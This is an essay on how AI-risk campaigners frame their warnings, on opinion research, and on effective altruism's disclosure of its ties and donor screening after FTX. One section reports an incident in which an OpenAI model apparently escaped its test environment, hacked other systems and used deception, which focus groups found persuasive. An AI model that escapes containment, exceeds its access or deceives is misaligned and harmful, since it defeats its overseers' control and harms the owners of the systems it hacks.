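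In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without saying who had written them. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's statement is hard to disagree with, so its popularity doesn't show how persuasive he would be on extinction.

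The subject of a warning affects how likely people say they are to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst overall, although they came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Campaigners who care about jobs therefore have good reason to talk about them, but those who mainly fear extinction have less reason to do so, because an audience that later discovers their real concern may feel tricked.

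### Engagious's tests of the Hugging Face story

The messenger matters less if people can check the evidence for themselves. In 2026, Engagious compared relying on the messenger with offering evidence people can check. It held one round of focus groups on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

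The first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei and left conservatives unconvinced. The second instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and used deception in the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

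The result is plausible, but its size is unknown because Engagious published no figures for the effect. It also didn't publish the number of participants or name a sponsor. Unlike the first script, the second also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped.

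Even a perfect comparison would be very imprecise with so few people. If 20 conservatives took part in each round, the share who were convinced would have to differ by about 30 percentage points between rounds before we could rule out chance, even if they were a random sample of conservatives. Focus groups are better for learning which arguments people understand, what they object to and what they compare AI with. These participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation". A survey experiment could then test the two scripts on a few thousand people.

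Another advantage of the Hugging Face story is that OpenAI confirmed the break-in and called it a "warning shot". Someone who distrusts EA might also distrust METR, which investigated the incident, because EA money has supported it. But OpenAI had every reason to play down its own failure. Such evidence still proves less than campaigners want. An AI that hacks a company is clearly dangerous, but a listener can accept that the hack happened and still doubt that a later model will kill everyone.

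### How candid to be about ties

An organisation that discloses its ties to EA may lose some listeners, but it risks losing more by hiding them. Suppose that disclosing a tie lowers trust by 5 points, and that hiding it lowers trust by 20 points if somebody finds out and not at all otherwise. Hiding the tie then loses less trust on average only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. That chance is close to 100% for signatures on a public pledge or investments that newspapers have already reported.

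Research on crises also favours disclosing bad news before others do, a tactic lawyers call "stealing thunder". Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people considered an organisation more credible when it revealed its own crisis than when they learned of it from someone else. An AI researcher can list her funders where anyone interested will find them, and answer fully when asked. She needn't begin every talk with Bankman-Fried, because most listeners have never connected him with AI.

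A more basic reason for honesty, which the calculation leaves out, is that a legislator deciding whether to trust an adviser has a legitimate interest in knowing who pays him, even if she would never find out on her own. A movement that asks AI companies to disclose the dangers of their models would also struggle to justify concealing its own conflicts of interest.

The Centre for Effective Altruism chose to be more open in 2026. Its head, Robinson, told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to do so because "people are curious to learn about us now", eNCA reported. He admitted that EA's ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand and said that the movement could explain them better. He cited attendance at an EA conference in New York in October as evidence of recovery, but people who attend such conferences already tend to like EA. The Centre was less optimistic in its progress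 report on 2025. *Building sustainable momentum* reported that work on EA's image outside the community had not yet produced results.

Explaining effective altruism (EA) helps people who have misunderstood it, but it won't persuade people who understand it well and think its leaders showed poor judgement over FTX. They would want to see that those leaders now choose their donors and partners differently.

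### Screening donors and associates

Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. Robinson says it also keeps a private list of people whose money it will not accept, and that at least one project decided against approaching a donor because of the new rules. The case for screening large gifts is strong, since a single bad donor led to the settlement, a year of legal work and the loss of much of the charity's reputation.

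But Robinson doubts that the new checks would have uncovered FTX's fraud. They rely on a database of legal cases and reported misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had no record. Only a financial audit by experts might have found the missing money, and few donors would let a charity audit their companies. Time reported that several former colleagues had told EA leaders about his alleged dishonesty as early as 2018. A charity could therefore learn more by asking people who have worked with a donor, and it could require someone to record and answer any warning.

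Acting on such warnings means turning away some honest donors. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 large donors are frauds, and that a charity's check catches half of the frauds but wrongly flags 5% of the honest donors. The charity would refuse 5 frauds and about 50 honest donors, and would still accept 5 frauds. If every donor offered the same amount, it would lose about 5% of its income from honest donors. That might be worthwhile for a rich charity, but a small group with only one possible funder could close if the check flagged that funder.

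Charities can limit the damage from frauds they miss by not spending money before it arrives, keeping a reserve, keeping their projects legally separate and not relying on one donor for most of their budget. These precautions work even when nobody suspects the donor, so they are probably more worthwhile than increasingly intrusive checks.

Screening staff and associates has different drawbacks. Effective Ventures asked recent board candidates about possible controversies in their past, spoke to people who had worked with them and reviewed their social media. Such checks are reasonable for trustees who control millions of dollars, but they could exclude ordinary members merely for having awkward friends or unpopular opinions. Scrutiny already puts some people off. A commenter on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* who had tried to hire leaders for EA organisations said several had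 declined because they didn't want the EA Forum discussing their personal lives.

A movement that excludes everyone who might embarrass it will also tend to become more uniform, and its members will learn to keep their doubts to themselves. That is dangerous for people whose work depends on noticing mistakes. The colleagues who warned about Bankman-Fried in 2018, for example, were criticising a popular and generous donor. Strict rules about conduct, such as bans on fraud, harassment or threats, discourage dissent much less than rules about opinions. Under a rule about opinions, a cautious charity in the early 2010s might well have rejected someone for saying that AI could wipe out humanity.
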